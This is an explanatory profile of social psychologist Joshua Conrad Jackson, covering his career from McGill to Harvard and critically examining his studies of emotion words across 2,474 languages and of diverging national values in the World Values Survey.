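# Joshua Conrad Jackson: Career and Research on Culture, Emotion, Religion and Automation

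## Who is Joshua Conrad Jackson, and where has he worked?

Joshua Conrad Jackson is a social psychologist and an assistant professor of psychology at Harvard University. He joined Harvard on 1 July 2026 from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. According to his Harvard department page, *Joshua Conrad Jackson*, he wants to know how human psychology changes as societies grow larger, more diverse, richer and more connected. He has studied social changes ranging from the formation of early states to the spread of robots and social media.

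Joshua Conrad Jackson is easy to confuse with Joshua Jackson, another psychologist, who works at Washington University in St. Louis. The university's *Joshua Jackson* describes him as an associate professor with a doctorate from the University of Illinois who studies how personality develops and how to measure it.

Jackson's field is cultural evolution, the study of how people pass on beliefs, norms and practices, and how these vary and change over generations. This happens partly through selective social learning, in which people copy some people and ideas more than others. Over enough generations, that bias can change what a whole population believes without any genetic change. Researchers in the field therefore put much effort into studying the psychology of learning, and the Culture, Cognition, and Coevolution Lab, another Harvard group, puts it at the core of its theory.

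In *Generalized Morality Culturally Evolves as an Adaptive Heuristic in Large Social Networks*, Jackson, Halberstadt and five colleagues (2023) distinguish a "localized" view of moral character from a "generalized" one. Someone with a localized view can think a neighbour is generous with food and unreliable about debts, and see no contradiction. Someone with a generalized view ranks people on a single scale from bad to good, so one criminal conviction can ruin a person's whole reputation. Detailed local knowledge works well in a village where everybody has watched everybody else for years, but hardly anyone has it among strangers, where a rough overall verdict becomes a useful shortcut for guessing who will cooperate. If people who use the shortcut pick better partners, and others learn it from them, the generalized view should spread as social networks grow, without anyone planning it.

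To test ideas like this, Jackson combines experiments with methods that are less common in behavioural science, according to the University of Chicago's *Joshua Conrad Jackson*: natural language processing (the analysis of text by computer), quantitative work on ethnographies, and agent-based modelling. In an agent-based model, the researcher programs many simulated individuals with simple rules, lets them interact, and observes what pattern emerges in the group.

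### From McGill to Harvard

Jackson earned his first degree, in psychology and East Asian history, at McGill University in Montreal. According to his HuffPost contributor's note, he graduated in 2013 with first class honours and then held research positions at the University of Otago in New Zealand and the University of Maryland. International Policy Digest gives the same sequence.

He went from Maryland to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for a doctorate in social psychology. He was there by 2016, when he won a graduate research fellowship from the National Science Foundation, according to the *News* page of the Deepest Beliefs Lab, the research group of social psychologist Kurt Gray, one of his two advisers. He received a second award from the foundation, a GROW summer fellowship, in 2017.

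ProSocial World's *Joshua Conrad Jackson*, a profile from his doctoral years, lists interests recognisable from his later work: the earliest moments of group formation, the effect of ecology on how strictly groups enforce their norms, and the psychological factors that predict religious belief. At the end of 2016 he also had an article on the organisation's site arguing that field sites for the study of cultural evolution should span several cultures, methods and disciplines, as his later work did. Outside his research he edited and co-hosted a podcast for Useful Science, a non-profit group that writes short summaries of scientific papers for the public.

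Chicago Booth also lists two undated stays as a visiting scholar, one in Germany at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History and the other at the University of Melbourne.

The best record of Jackson's doctorate is the *curriculum vitae* of his other adviser, the emotion researcher Kristen Lindquist. Lindquist (2023) dates his comprehensive examinations to autumn 2019 and his master's thesis, on the cultural evolution of morality, to autumn 2020. He proposed his dissertation the same term and defended it in spring 2021. The dissertation, *Moral concept theory: Cultural evolution, social cognition and the bridge from cooperation to morality*, had the same subject as the master's thesis, which makes the short gap between them less surprising. The paper on generalized morality, published two years later, continues that work.

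After Chapel Hill he became a postdoctoral fellow in the Dispute Resolution Research Center at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. The centre supports research and teaching on conflict and collaboration, according to Charpied's *DRRC Breakthrough Award Nominations*. His dissertation, on the origins of moral concepts, had also focused on cooperation between people with divergent interests. During these years he began to describe his work in more practical terms. An author's note in The Conversation from the end of the fellowship mentions the implications of cultural change for leadership, conflict and people's dealings with technology. He had published more than 50 papers and book chapters before starting his first professorship.

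Jackson became a Neubauer Family Assistant Professor at Chicago Booth in 2023. He joined the behavioural science faculty and taught negotiation, including the strategies negotiators use and how they reach a deal. This subject is close to what Kellogg's centre studies but differs from most of his published work. He was also linked to the UChicago Data Science Institute, which divides his interests between the deep past, where he has studied migration, warfare and urbanisation, and present trends such as algorithms, climate change and economic inequality.

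He stayed at Chicago for about three years. At Harvard he directs a new group, the Cultural Dynamics Lab. Harvard has advertised for a full-time research assistant to work on a series of projects about the cultural evolution of social categories, the groups into which people sort one another. The assistant would collect and analyse large sets of social media posts and other text, write agent-based models and design experiments. Jackson used the same methods at Chicago. The advertisement names no particular categories and reports no results, so it indicates only the lab's direction.

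### Two advisers, two lines of work

Jackson's main adviser in graduate school was probably Gray, with Lindquist as a second, closely involved adviser. Lindquist lists Jackson among the graduate students she supervised, but she records that she "served on" his master's and dissertation committees rather than chairing them. Gray most likely chaired both. His laboratory announced Jackson's fellowships and grants from 2016 to 2020, and Deepest Beliefs Lab's *People* lists Jackson as a former member. That list would be weak evidence on its own, since it also includes Cameron Doyle, whose master's committee Lindquist chaired.

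Gray studies what he calls people's deepest beliefs. The Deepest Beliefs Lab's *Papers* has 61 entries under morality, 29 under mind perception (the judgement that another being can think, act and feel), 23 under artificial intelligence and 10 under religion. LaFaro (2024) reports in *Outrage Explained* that Gray founded a centre for the science of moral understanding at Chapel Hill in 2019. He moved to Ohio State University in 2025. Jackson's research on religion comes out of this laboratory. He, Gray and Neil Hester wrote a 2018 paper on how Americans picture the face of God, which spread widely online. The lab also lists a 2021 article on religious change, written with Nava Caluori and the cultural psychologist Michele Gelfand. Jackson's later studies of supernatural explanation and of robots and religion draw on the same interests.

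Lindquist studies emotion, particularly the role that language and concepts play in it. She belongs to a school that holds that people construct emotions from more basic ingredients, such as bodily sensations and learned concepts. On this view, a word like "anger" not only labels a feeling but also helps a person make sense of a racing heart and a bad mood as that feeling. People who learn different emotion words may therefore learn to sort their feelings differently, which is a reason to compare languages. Jackson's 2019 comparison of emotion words across languages, published in *Science* with Lindquist as last author, follows from this idea. (Its coauthor R. D. Gray is not Kurt Gray.) Jackson and Lindquist went on to write about text analysis as a tool for psychologists, the cultural evolution of emotion, and how the pleasantness of words is related to changes in vocabulary.

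Jackson wrote his dissertation on morality, the main topic of his adviser Gray. He approached it partly through moral concepts, and the study of concepts is closer to the work of his other adviser, Lindquist.

### Collaborators

Social psychologists seldom have the skills to compare languages on a large scale. Joseph Watts, who studies cultural evolution, and Johann-Mattis List, a historical linguist, brought comparative language data and the methods for handling it. Both co-wrote the 2019 emotion paper and the 2022 article on text analysis with Jackson. Watts also worked with him on a study of supernatural explanations in 114 societies, which used ethnographic evidence.

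Kai Chi Yam and Adam Waytz brought research on automation and work to their collaboration with Jackson. The three of them and two others wrote *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Yam and Waytz already had ties to Jackson's circle. Yam had led a 2020 paper, with Jackson as second author, on the rise in support for world leaders as COVID-19 spread. Waytz had shared a prize for theoretical innovation with Kurt Gray and Liane Young in 2013. Gray, Yam and Waytz have since written a handbook chapter on the psychology of robots and AI without Jackson, so the automation research is better seen as a group's work than as Jackson's alone.

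In 2023, Jackson published a theoretical article with William Brady, Björn Lindström and Molly Crockett on how social learning changes when algorithms come between the people who post on social media and the people who learn from them. The Chicago Culture Lab lists it under *computational cultural psychology*. The article relates to cultural evolution because, if selective learning changes a culture, software that decides whose posts people see influences that selection. Chicago Booth presents it as policy-relevant work on how algorithms could add to political polarisation and false beliefs.

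Jackson has since moved into very large-scale measurement. In 2025 he announced on his Bluesky page, *Joshua Conrad Jackson*, two preprints that each drew on about two billion social media posts or comments. Curtis Puryear, a former postdoctoral researcher in Gray's laboratory who had moved to Kellogg, was first author of one, on the growth of moralised language. A first-year doctoral student led the other, on the tone of online discussion. That November Jackson also announced a journal special issue on "historical psychology" that he had edited with Mohammad Atari. It included articles on love, racial identity, well-being and religion in the past.

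At Chicago he ran a joint laboratory with two cultural psychologists, Thomas Talhelm of Booth and Shigehiro Oishi of the psychology department. In Chicago Culture Lab's *Our Group*, the three asked how cultural variation evolved, whether researchers could have predicted it from geography, environment and institutions, and how globalisation and new technology are changing it. Oishi brought socioecological psychology, the study of how people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour adapt to their natural and social surroundings. He did much to popularise the term in social psychology.

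Talhelm brought another example of the same idea. He and X. Dong reported in 2024 that people quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice were more collectivistic than people assigned to farm wheat. Researchers who find that rice and wheat farmers think differently usually cannot rule out that different sorts of people chose each crop, or settled in different regions, to begin with. Quasi-random assignment makes that explanation much less plausible. Jackson's own historical and cross-cultural research rarely has this advantage, because societies do not get their languages or religions by random assignment.

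### Awards

Most of Jackson's prizes are for early-career work. He won the John and Beatrice Whiting Award for an outstanding graduate student from the Society for Cross-Cultural Research, and the Dissertation Award from the Society for Experimental Social Psychology.

In 2022, while he was at Northwestern, he was one of six winners of the SAGE Emerging Scholar Award. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *2022 early mid career awards announcement*, the prize recognises early-career scholars with doctorates for outstanding achievements in teaching, research or service to the field. He also holds the Early Career Award of the International Association for Conflict Management. Harvard mentions this award but his earlier Chicago biographies do not, so it is probably the most recent. Gray's laboratory also lists two research grants, in 2019 and 2020, from Templeton,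 a family of foundations that funds much of the scientific study of religion.

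## Do emotion words mean the same thing in different languages?

Dictionaries translate the English word "love" as *sevgi* in Turkish and *szerelem* in Hungarian, but they don't show whether speakers of the three languages mean the same thing by these words. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (*Science*, December 2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues tried to answer that question for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages.

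The paper addressed an old dispute. Early theories of emotion drew on Darwin and held that evolution gave mammals a small set of basic emotions, such as anger and sadness, from which all others derive. If these theories are right, languages everywhere should have words for the same few emotions, and their words for "anger", for example, should have fairly similar meanings. Basic-emotion theories allow for cultural differences, but they seldom predict which cultures will differ or how.

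According to constructionist theories, which Jackson's adviser Lindquist favours, no brain structure is dedicated to anger or sadness. If people instead build emotions partly from learned concepts, emotion words should vary in meaning between languages. Their meanings should be more similar among groups with a history of contact or common ancestry, because those groups learned from the same sources. Since all humans have similar bodies, constructionists still expect two dimensions of meaning to be universal, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and activation (how much bodily arousal goes with it). Other researchers have proposed dominance, certainty, sociality, and the urge to approach or avoid as universal dimensions.

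Experiments had not settled the matter. In 1971 Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported that people in remote Papua New Guinea matched posed faces to emotional situations about as often as North Americans did. Later fieldwork in small societies found much more variation. Jackson and colleagues suspected that the designs were partly responsible, because studies tended to find universality when they trained participants and made them choose from a fixed list, but not when they had fewer constraints. Most studies had also compared only two groups. The dispute continues. *The unity of sense and mind*, a 2026 review, describes the same two traditions. Researchers in one cite infants and animals that can tell emotional cues apart, while those in the other cite evidence that language affects how people recognise emotions.

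### From shared words to clusters

The 2019 study relied on colexification, the use of one word for two or more distinct concepts. For example, English "funny" means both "humorous" and "odd". Languages often use one word for concepts that their speakers find similar, so shared words give a clue to how people group ideas. An earlier study of 81 languages by Hyejin Youn and colleagues found that languages more often use one word for "water" and "sea" than for "sun" and "water". It also found that such patterns for natural objects are much the same everywhere.

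In Persian, the word *ænduh* means both "grief" and "regret". In the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan, *dard* means both "grief" and "anxiety". A dictionary would translate either word as "grief". Jackson and colleagues inferred that Persian speakers may understand grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

Two words are weak evidence on their own, so the researchers combined many such cases into networks. The data came from CLICS, a database that Johann-Mattis List and others had assembled from existing word lists. In each network the points are emotion concepts, and a line joins two concepts if some language has one word for both. The line is heavier when more languages share the pattern. The team built one network for all the languages together and one for each of 20 language families. An algorithm then sorted each family's concepts into clusters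 with more links inside them than between them. The team had chosen families whose networks divided clearly in this way.

To compare two families, the researchers needed a score for how far their clusters agree. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at every possible pair of concepts and asks whether each family puts the two in the same cluster:

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), where E = A × B / N

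N is the total number of pairs, A is the number grouped together in the first family, B is the number grouped together in the second, and S is the number grouped together in both. E is the value of S expected by chance. Identical clusterings score 1, chance-level agreement scores 0, and agreement below chance scores negative.

The correction matters because two families can agree on some pairs by chance. Suppose one family groups grief with regret and anxiety with fear, while another groups grief, anxiety and fear and leaves regret alone. Four concepts make six possible pairs. The first family groups two of these pairs, the second groups three, and they share one, anxiety and fear. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is also 2 × 3 / 6 = 1, so the index is 0 even though the families agree on that pair.

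### Results

Across all pairs of families, the emotion clusters had a mean index of 0.09, barely above chance. Odd labels in the database could produce low agreement for any set of words, so Jackson and colleagues repeated the analysis with colour concepts for comparison. These also vary across languages, but their index was 0.35. The gap remained when they compared equal numbers of colour and emotion concepts.

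They also ran a stricter comparison that kept only the pairs of families whose clusters matched better than chance, because a network with few links leaves many concepts isolated, which can artificially lower the index. The mean rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Some rise was inevitable, since removing the pairs with the weakest agreement raises the average. But this selection favours universality, and emotions still scored well below colours.

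Jackson, Watts and colleagues later wrote in *From Text to Thought* (2021) that emotion clusters varied more than three times as much as colour clusters. The figure seems to come from dividing 0.35 by 0.09, but these are agreement scores, so their ratio doesn't show how many times more emotion clusters varied. In the stricter comparison, the same division gives less than two. It is safer to say only that emotions vary more than colours.

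Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, link "anxiety" closely with "fear", while Austroasiatic languages link it with "grief" and "regret". According to *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019), Austronesian languages associate "surprise" with "fear", and Tai-Kadai languages associate it with "hope" and "want". Jackson asked readers to imagine how speakers of each group's languages might react to people jumping out from behind the furniture.

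To look for what was universal in the meanings, the researchers asked 200 people online to rate the emotion concepts, along with five neutral words such as "ordinary", on the six proposed dimensions. A statistical model used the ratings to predict which cluster each concept belonged to, and the team removed one dimension at a time to see how much worse the model fitted. Removing valence worsened the fit most in 13 of 19 language families, and removing activation worsened it most in the other six. The model did not work for the twentieth family, Nuclear Macro-Je, because only one of its clusters had more than one emotion. The average loss of fit was 323.5 for valence and 208.8 for activation, while the next largest was 35.8, for approach and avoidance.

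The choice of neutral words may have favored valence and activation. The model tested how well each dimension separated emotion clusters from those words, and neutral words have little valence or activation, more or less by definition. Still, other work on colexification is consistent with the result for valence. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, found that the concepts with the strongest connections to other emotions were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, also reported that these networks contain information about the emotional meaning of words.

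Low agreement is compatible with universal structure because valence mostly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and languages can divide up the unpleasant ones in many ways. In the invented example above, both families group only unpleasant emotions together and still score 0. Even the broad division has exceptions, as some Austronesian languages have one word for "pity" and "love". Jackson said in Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as “Love” Mean Different Things in Different Languages* that both sides of the old debate "have some merit".

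### Does a shared word show a shared concept?

In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, the commentary that *Science* printed with the study, Majid questioned whether Persian has two concepts that share one word. Some languages have a single term for everything from green to blue, and it seems simpler to say that their speakers have one concept, "grue", than that they have separate concepts of green and blue with the same name. Persian *ænduh* may likewise have one meaning that English splits in two. Majid did not think this undermined the main finding. If the concepts themselves differ, there may be even more variation than the networks show, but the networks become harder to compare, because the point labelled "grief" does not represent quite the same concept in each.

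A more damaging possibility is that shared words are a poor guide to similarity of meaning. Some are accidents of sound, like English "sun" and "son". These seldom recur across many languages, so counting the languages in which two meanings share a word filters out most of them. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Aligning Alignments*, objected more broadly that researchers had assumed a tight link between colexification and similarity of meaning without validating it directly at scale. They compared colexification with word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in text. In 16 languages, the two methods disagreed about individual words but agreed much more closely on whole domains, such as kinship. This is fairly reassuring for the 2019 study's main claim, which concerns a whole domain, but less so for examples like *ænduh*, which concern individual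 words.

There is now better evidence for the general link between colexification and similarity in meaning. Rubehn (2026), in *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes*, tested several measures of meaning against human judgements of similarity. The best measure built from colexifications alone correlated with those judgements at 0.72, compared with 0.49 for a general-purpose language model given short definitions of the concepts. The test covered basic vocabulary of all kinds, so the link may be weaker for emotions.

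The absence of a shared word is harder to interpret. Speakers benefit from distinguishing some very similar concepts, which is why hardly any language uses one word for Tuesday and Thursday. *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a Pompeu Fabra University release about a study of nearly 2,000 languages, attributes patterns of word reuse to a balance between economy and clarity. Two emotions might therefore have separate words because people see them as different, or because confusing them would cause problems.

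Two recent results seem to weaken the inference about Persian and Dargwa further. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found that a translation model covering some 200 languages represented two concepts as more similar if other languages had one word for both, even when the researchers looked only at languages with separate words. The model may have carried patterns over from one language to another because it was trained on many at once. But a poster listed for the annual meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language (SNL, 2026) reports something similar in people: relations between concepts that share a word in other languages affected brain responses even though French has no shared word for them. If speakers without the shared word make the same connection, colexification does track how people relate concepts, but it is weaker evidence that Persian and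 Dargwa speakers relate grief to other emotions differently. Neither result is specific to emotion.

Inferring people's feelings from their words is harder than inferring their concepts. The Max Planck Institute went further than the paper with a headline saying that evolution affects "How Humans Feel Feelings". Jackson and colleagues conceded that language may be an imprecise measure of experience, but argued that word use can still reveal which emotions people experience as similar. They called systematic variation in experience an "intriguing possibility". Majid noted that studies of whether emotion words change emotional experience have produced conflicting evidence. In one study that suggests they don't, Disa Sauter and two colleagues (2011) tested speakers of Yucatec Maya, which has no separate words for anger and disgust. These speakers, like German speakers, still perceived angry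 and disgusted faces as belonging to different categories. A basic-emotion theorist can therefore accept all the numerical results in the 2019 paper and still maintain that people everywhere feel the same few emotions but name them differently.

### Thin word lists

Missing data could produce low agreement even between families whose emotion words had the same meanings. A family with no recorded links between emotions would have A = 0 and S = 0, and would score 0 against every other family. All 20 families had some recorded links, but some had fewer than others.

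Two of Jackson's coauthors on the 2019 paper, List and Robert Forkel, have since helped show that many of the word lists are short. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, found that only 1,674 of the 3,156 language varieties in the 2020 version of CLICS had at least 250 word forms, the minimum its editors had intended. The database also missed some colexifications. Vietnamese *xanh* means both "blue" and "green", but the software filed it under a single concept, "blue or green", and recorded no link between the two colors. The new version sets a minimum list size for each language variety and restores many of these links. An obvious check on the 2019 results would be to rerun the comparison with this version.

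Jackson and colleagues answer such worries mainly by comparing emotion words with colour words, which came from the same database and agreed much better. This rules out a fault that affects all words equally. The comparison works less well if emotion words are missing more often than colour words, and they may be, since the linguist Morris Swadesh's classic 100-item word list has five colours and almost no emotions. Colours are also easier to point at, and Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite evidence that concrete concepts are more likely to have translatable meanings. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between concrete and abstract words rather than from anything special about emotion.

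Evidence from outside CLICS is more helpful. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites both the 2019 study and work by Bill Thompson and colleagues for the finding that emotion words align less well across languages than words in other domains. Thompson's group used word embeddings, which do not depend on thin word lists. So emotion words probably vary in meaning more than most words, although 0.09 may be too low an estimate of how closely they align across languages.

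### Distance and descent

Language families that are geographically closer had more similar emotion clusters. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.26, or −0.29 in the stricter comparison.

The relationship is weak, with distance accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in similarity (the square of the correlation), and 8 per cent in the stricter comparison. The reported p-value is also probably too low, because it assumes that the 190 pairs of families are independent, when each of the 20 families appears in 19 pairs. But distance is a crude measure of contact. Austronesian languages stretch from Madagascar to Easter Island, so no single figure can represent their distance from another family. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the real association may be stronger.

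Jackson and colleagues attribute the pattern to trade, conquest, migration and common ancestry, and see it as support for the constructionist claim that people learn emotion concepts socially. Majid offered a methodological explanation. Much of what linguists know about small languages comes from word lists, which they often collect through a regional common language. If a linguist asks for "grief" in Russian across the Caucasus, the answers may resemble each other partly because the same Russian word prompted them. Jackson and colleagues argue in their supplement that technical and sampling artefacts are unlikely to explain the variation in emotion meanings. If collection methods caused the geographic pattern, colour words from the same lists should also be more alike in languages that are closer together.

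Majid also pointed out that the study cannot separate borrowing from inheritance. English took *schadenfreude* from German, but "rue" and German *Reue* both descend from a word in their common ancestor. This correlation seems more likely to reflect borrowing than inheritance, because it compares different language families rather than languages in the same family, such as English and German. Linguists generally place languages in separate families when they cannot demonstrate a common ancestor.

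Majid suggested that researchers use language family trees to study the question. Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this for general vocabulary in *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns*, modelling how languages in the Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic families gained and lost colexifications over time. Pairs of concepts that people associate strongly shared a word across more of the tree and changed slowly. Pairs that languages readily borrow words for changed faster. The three families also differed considerably, possibly because of regional and cultural influences. The same method could show whether a link such as "pity" and "love" was inherited from an ancestral language, but this would require much fuller records of emotion words.

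### Language as a psychological method

*From Text to Thought*, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, argues that language analysis is at least as valuable to psychology as questionnaires, brain imaging and measures of implicit bias. It draws on two traditions. Natural language processing can handle millions of real-life posts, speeches or books, which helps address the problems of small samples and artificial tasks. Comparative linguistics covers thousands of languages, including those of small societies that psychologists rarely visit. The article estimates that only about 5 per cent of people speak English as a first language, while English speakers probably account for more than 99 per cent of the language-analysis research in psychology journals.

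The article also explains why psychologists need linguists' knowledge of history. Studies of culture often treat countries as independent cases, but countries such as Italy and Spain share much of their vocabulary and history. Related cases can produce a correlation without a causal link. This is known as Galton's problem. One well-known finding, that places with more infectious disease are more politically conservative, was no longer statistically significant once researchers controlled for language family and region.

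Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that language groups and cultural groups do not always coincide, that undetected borrowing can make languages look more closely related than they are, and that language only roughly approximates experience. They recommended combining evidence from language with experiments and surveys. They were more confident about colexification itself, and cited its high correlation with word embeddings in one study as validation of both methods. Karidi and colleagues' later result suggests that this validation holds better for domains than for single words.

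*Free Association Database for a 62-Word Dataset Including Emotion and Colour Terms* (Jonauskaite, Epicoco and colleagues, 2025) records the words that come to mind when people in 14 countries read emotion and colour terms, the two domains compared in the 2019 study. Researchers can use the data to check whether speakers also closely associate emotions that share a word. So far the database covers six Indo-European languages and one Uralic language, Estonian.

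## How do values and beliefs change as societies change?

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has collected answers from people in dozens of countries about family, morality, religion and politics, which lets researchers track how values change. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used it in *Worldwide divergence of values* to test whether national values are becoming more alike. They concluded that values have grown further apart, mainly because rich Western countries have moved away from the rest of the world.

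Classic modernization theories predicted that countries would become more like Western democracies as they industrialised, traded and adopted the same technology. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that this change depended on wealth, with people in richer and more secure countries caring less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression. His colleague Christian Welzel calls the resulting attitudes "emancipative values", which include tolerance of divorce and homosexuality.

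Other scholars expected differences to last or grow. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that there are "multiple modernities", so countries can develop economically without becoming Western. Samuel Huntington predicted that old religious and civilisational divisions would return after the Cold War. In 1969, the historian Fernand Braudel had argued that poverty kept medieval civilisations similar and that escaping it allowed them to become more different.

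Inglehart is hard to place in either camp. Jackson and Medvedev read his theory as predicting convergence on Western individualism, at least among countries that become rich. But Talhelm (2026) points out in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that Inglehart expected "parallel trajectories", in which all countries move in the same direction and the gaps between them remain.

### Measuring divergence

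The survey has had seven waves, the last ending in the early 2020s. Each wave interviews a new representative sample, so the survey follows countries rather than individuals. Jackson and Medvedev used data from the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents. Of the 1,011 questions in the combined data, they kept 40 that had appeared in every wave and could broadly count as values, such as whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities children should learn. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country.

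They then measured divergence in two ways. "Value variation" is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question in one wave. "Value distinctiveness" is a country's distance from the middle of the world's countries:

d = |m − M|

Here m is the country's average on a question and M is the median of all the countries' averages. In the third wave, for example, Albania scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work and the median was 0.55, so Albania's distance was 0.02. Combining these distances across all 40 questions gives the country's overall score.

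Both measures rose over time. Variation increased on 27 of the 40 values, but the average increase was small, about 0.004 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale. Variation rose far more on a few values. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of children's obedience. Divorce, suicide and abortion were the other three of the seven most divergent values. Countries generally diverged more on questions that were more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). Whether a question concerned religion and tradition made no reliable difference.

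### Canada and Hong Kong

Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong to show that values can change differently in places with similar economic growth. GDP per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over that period, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. People in both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

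Their second example of divergence, which Talhelm also uses, is less convincing. The share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada. The two places moved in opposite directions, but the gap between them shrank from 34 percentage points to 5, so their values on this question converged.

Australia and Pakistan diverged more clearly. Between their first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but Australia started at 0.45, while Pakistan rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. The press release in Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* exaggerates this contrast, saying that the two countries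 disapproved of divorce equally decades ago and have since moved in opposite directions.

### Wealth and distance

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether five national characteristics predicted distinctive values: GDP per person, economic inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator. Only GDP per person did, with richer countries further from the world median. This pattern held in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. They suggest that wealth may promote emancipative values only in some regions. They do not claim to have shown that wealth causes the change, and note that Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese sovereignty in 1997.

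Wealth was the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values over the whole period, and rich countries tended to share values with each other. The standardised effect of geographic closeness rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religious populations also had similar values, even when they differed in wealth and location.

Jackson and Medvedev infer from the rising effect of distance that values have converged within regions. This inference is less secure than the main finding because the effect would also rise if distant countries grew apart while neighbours stayed as different as before. The comparison also uses 11 countries (55 pairs) from the first wave and 52 (1,326 pairs) from the seventh, so some of the increase may come from the countries that joined.

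More direct evidence from Europe suggests that political ties may matter as much as distance. Talhelm cites surveys showing that between 1992 and 2011, values converged among European Union members but diverged between the Union and its European neighbours. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) also reports a growing cultural divide along the continent's new geopolitical boundary, most marked in emancipative values.

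### How far does the conclusion hold?

Adding more varied countries to a survey can make values appear to diverge even if nobody's values change. To check for this, Jackson and Medvedev limited the analysis to countries surveyed repeatedly. The trend was about the same among the 54 countries with at least three waves, the 32 with at least four and the 18 with at least five. They also compared the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s using the same 33 countries throughout. Values in these countries were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the estimated change from the 2000s to the 2010s was slightly negative and not significant.

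So the survey's expansion does not explain the divergence, but values did not diverge at a steady rate from 1981 to 2022. Most of the widening on the seven leading values had happened by the fifth wave. Jackson and Medvedev's models suggest that divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular point.

The choice of questions matters more. Six of the seven most divergent values concern whether divorce, abortion, ending a life or kinds of sex that tradition forbids are acceptable. A survey with more questions about honesty, generosity or loyalty might show much less change. Countries' answers to the 40 questions also overlap so heavily that one underlying dimension accounts for 65 per cent of the variation, so the questions are not 40 independent tests. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that other questions could give different results.

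Most of the change in these seven values occurred in the West. Average support for them rose in Europe, Oceania, and North and South America, and stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Pakistan did shift towards obedience, but it was not typical. This makes it harder to accept the paper's suggestion that growing power has led non-Western countries to reaffirm their traditions. These data can't always distinguish a country that reaffirms its traditions from one that simply keeps them.

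It also leaves open whether the gaps are permanent. If nearly everyone in every country once condemned homosexuality, the spread between countries must have been small, and it would widen as some countries changed first and narrow again if others followed. Hong Kong's rating in 2020, 0.44, was not far below Canada's in 2000, which looks like the same path with a delay of two decades or more. But Asian and African averages have stayed level for four decades, which is a long time if those countries are on that path. Jackson and Medvedev raise the same question about religion in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which have grown rich without becoming secular. These countries may not have been rich for long enough, or Islam may have become part of a post-colonial identity that wealth strengthens.

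Earlier studies that found a worldwide shift towards individualism do not necessarily contradict the paper. They mostly tracked average values, which can rise in every country while the differences between countries grow, as happened with attitudes to homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to have more distinctive values. They suggest that growing consensus may pull a country away from the rest of the world, but the link may be partly arithmetic. On a scale with fixed ends, a country with an extreme average has little room for disagreement. For example, if 90 per cent of people choose an answer, they must agree more than if half do.

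### Explanations since 2024

The paper's data and code are open, but its critics do not appear to have published a reanalysis. Talhelm, Jackson's former Chicago colleague, has tried to explain the result by contrasting two ways of thinking about modernization. One treats it like radiation, which affects everybody in much the same way. The other treats it like water on a seed, because it gives people resources that they use according to the values they already hold, so existing differences grow. He also suggests that people may move to places that suit their values, that contact may make them more aware of their differences, and that politicians may exploit those differences.

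For his main new evidence, Talhelm tracked the cultural difference between China's rice and wheat regions over time, using census data on divorce, living alone and three-generation households to measure collectivism. The correlation between collectivism and rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. Rice provinces' economies had also grown slightly faster, so the difference should have shrunk if growth simply made people more individualistic.

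With only about 30 provinces, though, a rise of that size could easily be chance. The result also fits poorly with Talhelm's proposal that attitudes diverge while behaviours that depend on money, such as divorce and living alone, change in the same way everywhere. His Chinese index consists of such behaviours.

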